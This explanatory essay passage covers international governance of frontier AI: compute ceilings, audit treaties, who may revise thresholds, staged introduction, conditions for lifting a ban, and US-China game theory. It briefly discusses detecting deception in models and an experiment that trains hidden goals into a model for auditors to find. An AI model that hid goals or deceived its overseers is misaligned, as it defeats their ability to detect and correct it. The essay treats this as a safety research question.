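A mixed design uses compute to select runs for scrutiny and leaves the decision to auditors. The best-developed international version is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues propose after reviewing earlier treaty drafts. A developer that wanted to exceed a set amount of training compute would have to undergo audits of its models, information security and decision-making. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable.

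Some of the drafts have several levels. One would reserve runs above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and ban all runs above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Another would replace the numbers with levels of "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk, and prohibit development above the "unacceptable" level until there were adequate ways to control it.

The auditors would have to agree about danger as well as recognise it. If the American institute approved a run and the Chinese institute wanted to pause it, the treaty would need a rule for breaking the tie. Stopping the run would be safer, but each country could then obstruct the other's companies. If the run could continue, the treaty would only require companies to report their runs whenever the two institutes disagreed.

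Agreeing on the tests beforehand would help, because governments would find it much harder to agree on what counts as too dangerous once they knew whose model had failed. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion that testers start with the result that would persuade policymakers to step in, then design an experiment that could produce it. For example, two governments might accept that a model is too dangerous to release if it helps novices complete certain laboratory tasks in a randomised trial.

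The legal scholars Martin and Kelly would apply the limits to how developers build and deploy frontier AI, because outsiders can audit that process. Such a rule might require a developer to test a model at fixed points during training, keep its weights on approved servers, and stop when a test goes badly. Inspectors from rival states would probably agree more often about whether a company had run a test than about how dangerous its model was. But if the tests were poor, a developer could follow every step and still build something dangerous. Process rules therefore work best as a supplement to a ceiling until the tests improve.

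In the United States, *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) calls training compute a workable proxy for now but recommends that legal definitions change with the technology and focus more on capability. A treaty could make that change gradually. While the ceiling stayed at 10^24 FLOP, auditors could predict what each legal model would be able to do before its developer trained it, then compare the predictions with the results. If the predictions were mostly accurate for several years, governments could let developers with a good safety case train up to 3 × 10^24, then 10^25. Eventually, exceeding the ceiling would trigger a review instead of being banned. If auditors made a series of bad predictions, governments would lower the limit again. Pachocki similarly proposes tying each limit to progress in monitoring, but would have companies set the limits.

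Auditors who predict well at one scale may fail at the next. Small steps between scales make a serious surprise less likely, but they don't rule it out.

### Who may change the number

Even a treaty that never replaced its compute limit would have to adjust it. Heim and Koessler think regulators may need to revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. Most rules let someone who can act faster than a legislature make these changes.

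| Rule | Who can change the threshold | Who can block the change |
|---|---|---|
| EU's AI Act | European Commission | European Parliament or the member states' Council, normally within three months |
| President Biden's order (revoked) | Secretary of Commerce | Nobody named in the order |
| Draft treaty of 2023 | Member states, meeting at least once a year | |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Its technical body | The United States or China |

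The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when developments such as better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. But Ball and Ramakrishnan, in their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, doubt that a regulator could easily keep such criteria up to date. This is one reason they favor regulating companies instead of models.

Under MIRI's draft, the technical body's staff could test any model trained under the agreement to see how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. They would also watch for new ways to get more out of old models, such as better prompts. If they found a sudden danger, the head of the technical body could lower the ceiling immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both accepted it.

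That arrangement seems backwards. Scher and colleagues point out that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it. But the same rule would let one government cancel an emergency reduction by doing nothing. A developer with 1,000 H100s could wait out the month, then complete a run of 10^24 operations in 12 days. Drafters could instead keep an emergency reduction in force until both governments agreed to lift it. Either government might then refuse in bad faith, but that would restrict its own developers too.

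Larger changes to the draft agreement would also need the consent of both powers. Other members could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote on the result. This process is quick and reflects who builds most frontier AI, but a country that has to give up its own large training runs might be reluctant to accept it.

### Introducing the rules in stages

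No government is ready to sign the full agreement, so Scher and colleagues sketch a hypothetical way to build up to it, which they say is not a recommendation. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration on responsible AI and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries would start tracking chips and funding research into verification.

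In the second stage, the two governments would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would cover each system's purpose, abilities and hardware, along with the locations of data centres, but not the weights or algorithms. Each government would also notify the other before major training runs above an agreed size. This notification rule would apply for some time before any limit on compute, so inspectors could find out how well they can measure compute while mistakes would still do little harm.

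Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project would go in the opposite direction within the United States. They would start with the bluntest rule, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, because officials could enforce it with almost no preparation. They would then replace it with limits on how companies use compute or on which models may do AI research, and finally with the risk limit. They might skip the pause if catastrophic abilities still seemed far enough away.

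The better order depends on how soon the danger might arrive. MIRI's stages let diplomats build trust, but developers would keep training larger models in the meantime, and the agreement would permit any model that existed when it took effect. Starting with a pause avoids that problem, but a government has to accept the heaviest burden first, when it has the least evidence.

### Conditions for ending the ban

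MIRI's agreement would have no end date. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions for lifting the ban open, but suggest four:

- Researchers have a strong record, over a period of years, of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend).
- Experts broadly agree that the methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
- Governments have strong controls against misuse and against the spread of dangerous systems.
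- A cautious AI development project exists, under global monitoring.

Governments could add conditions about unemployment, concentration of power or the balance between states. Scher and colleagues think a pause of five years might reduce the risk substantially but could be too short, so they want an agreement that can last for decades. They also doubt that AI systems could quickly do the necessary research, because weaker systems may not be able to solve the problem and stronger ones may be unsafe to use for it.

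The first two conditions are hard to meet under a ban. Researchers could study existing models, some of them trained with hundreds of times the permitted compute, and might learn to detect deception in them reliably. But nobody would know whether the same methods worked on a much more capable system until somebody built one. Researchers would presumably find out through the monitored project, which would carry the risk that the ban was supposed to prevent. The conditions can reduce that risk and ensure that somebody takes it deliberately.

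"Strong" and "broadly agree" are also matters of opinion. Drafters could make them less so by listing experiments in advance. For instance, one team could train hidden goals into a large model, and another team would have to find and remove them. Success in many such trials wouldn't prove that a superintelligence was safe, but both governments could see whether the researchers had succeeded.

### A temporary ban that becomes permanent

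Critics have good reason to worry that governments would never lift the ban. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with a 25-year term, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Under MIRI's draft, if the United States or China had fallen behind the other in AI, it might use its veto to keep the ceiling in place, and companies that owned the largest old models would welcome the protection. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a more general dilemma, which is that AI changes so fast that acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed.

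An expiry date is the obvious remedy, and Third Way's *Check Before Launch* recommends that decisions to block or release a model be time-bound and, as far as possible, reversible. That is a good rule for a single product, but an expiry date on the ceiling would let either government end the ban by refusing to renew it, and nobody could reverse the training of a superintelligence. How seriously people take that danger will determine whether they want the ban to continue by default or to lapse unless both governments vote to keep it.

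A compromise would be to fix a date for reviewing the evidence, publish as much of it as possible, and require a government that blocks a change to explain why. Governments could still keep the ban, but they would find it harder to hide a bad reason for doing so.

### A ban that gives way under pressure

The opposite failure seems more likely. President Biden's reporting rule lasted less than 15 months, and the EU postponed some of its AI requirements before they took effect. Neither was a ban, and a ban would cost companies far more. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. If AI is such a technology, a lasting ceiling on training runs would have no clear precedent.

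Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, are more hopeful, arguing that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. That depends on what each government thinks it would gain by winning. Suppose a government values both sides holding back at 3, both racing at 1, and holding back alone at 0. If it values racing alone at 4, it should race whatever its rival does. If it values racing alone at only 2, because it fears losing control of its own system, it should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back and race if it expects its rival to race.

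So restraint could hold if leaders took the danger seriously and trusted the inspections. It could end quickly if a new leader took the danger less seriously. Under MIRI's draft, a country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the other members could use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, force. These threats might work against a small state, although sanctions didn't stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the non-proliferation treaty. They are much less credible against the United States or China.

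Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's chips. A country would then gain very little by withdrawing. But a government might use the switch in an unrelated crisis and harm hospitals and businesses that depend on those chips, so neither power is likely to accept one soon.

Suspicion alone could also create this pressure. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A false report of such a project could push them to do so, so inspectors would have to be able to disprove accusations as well as confirm them.
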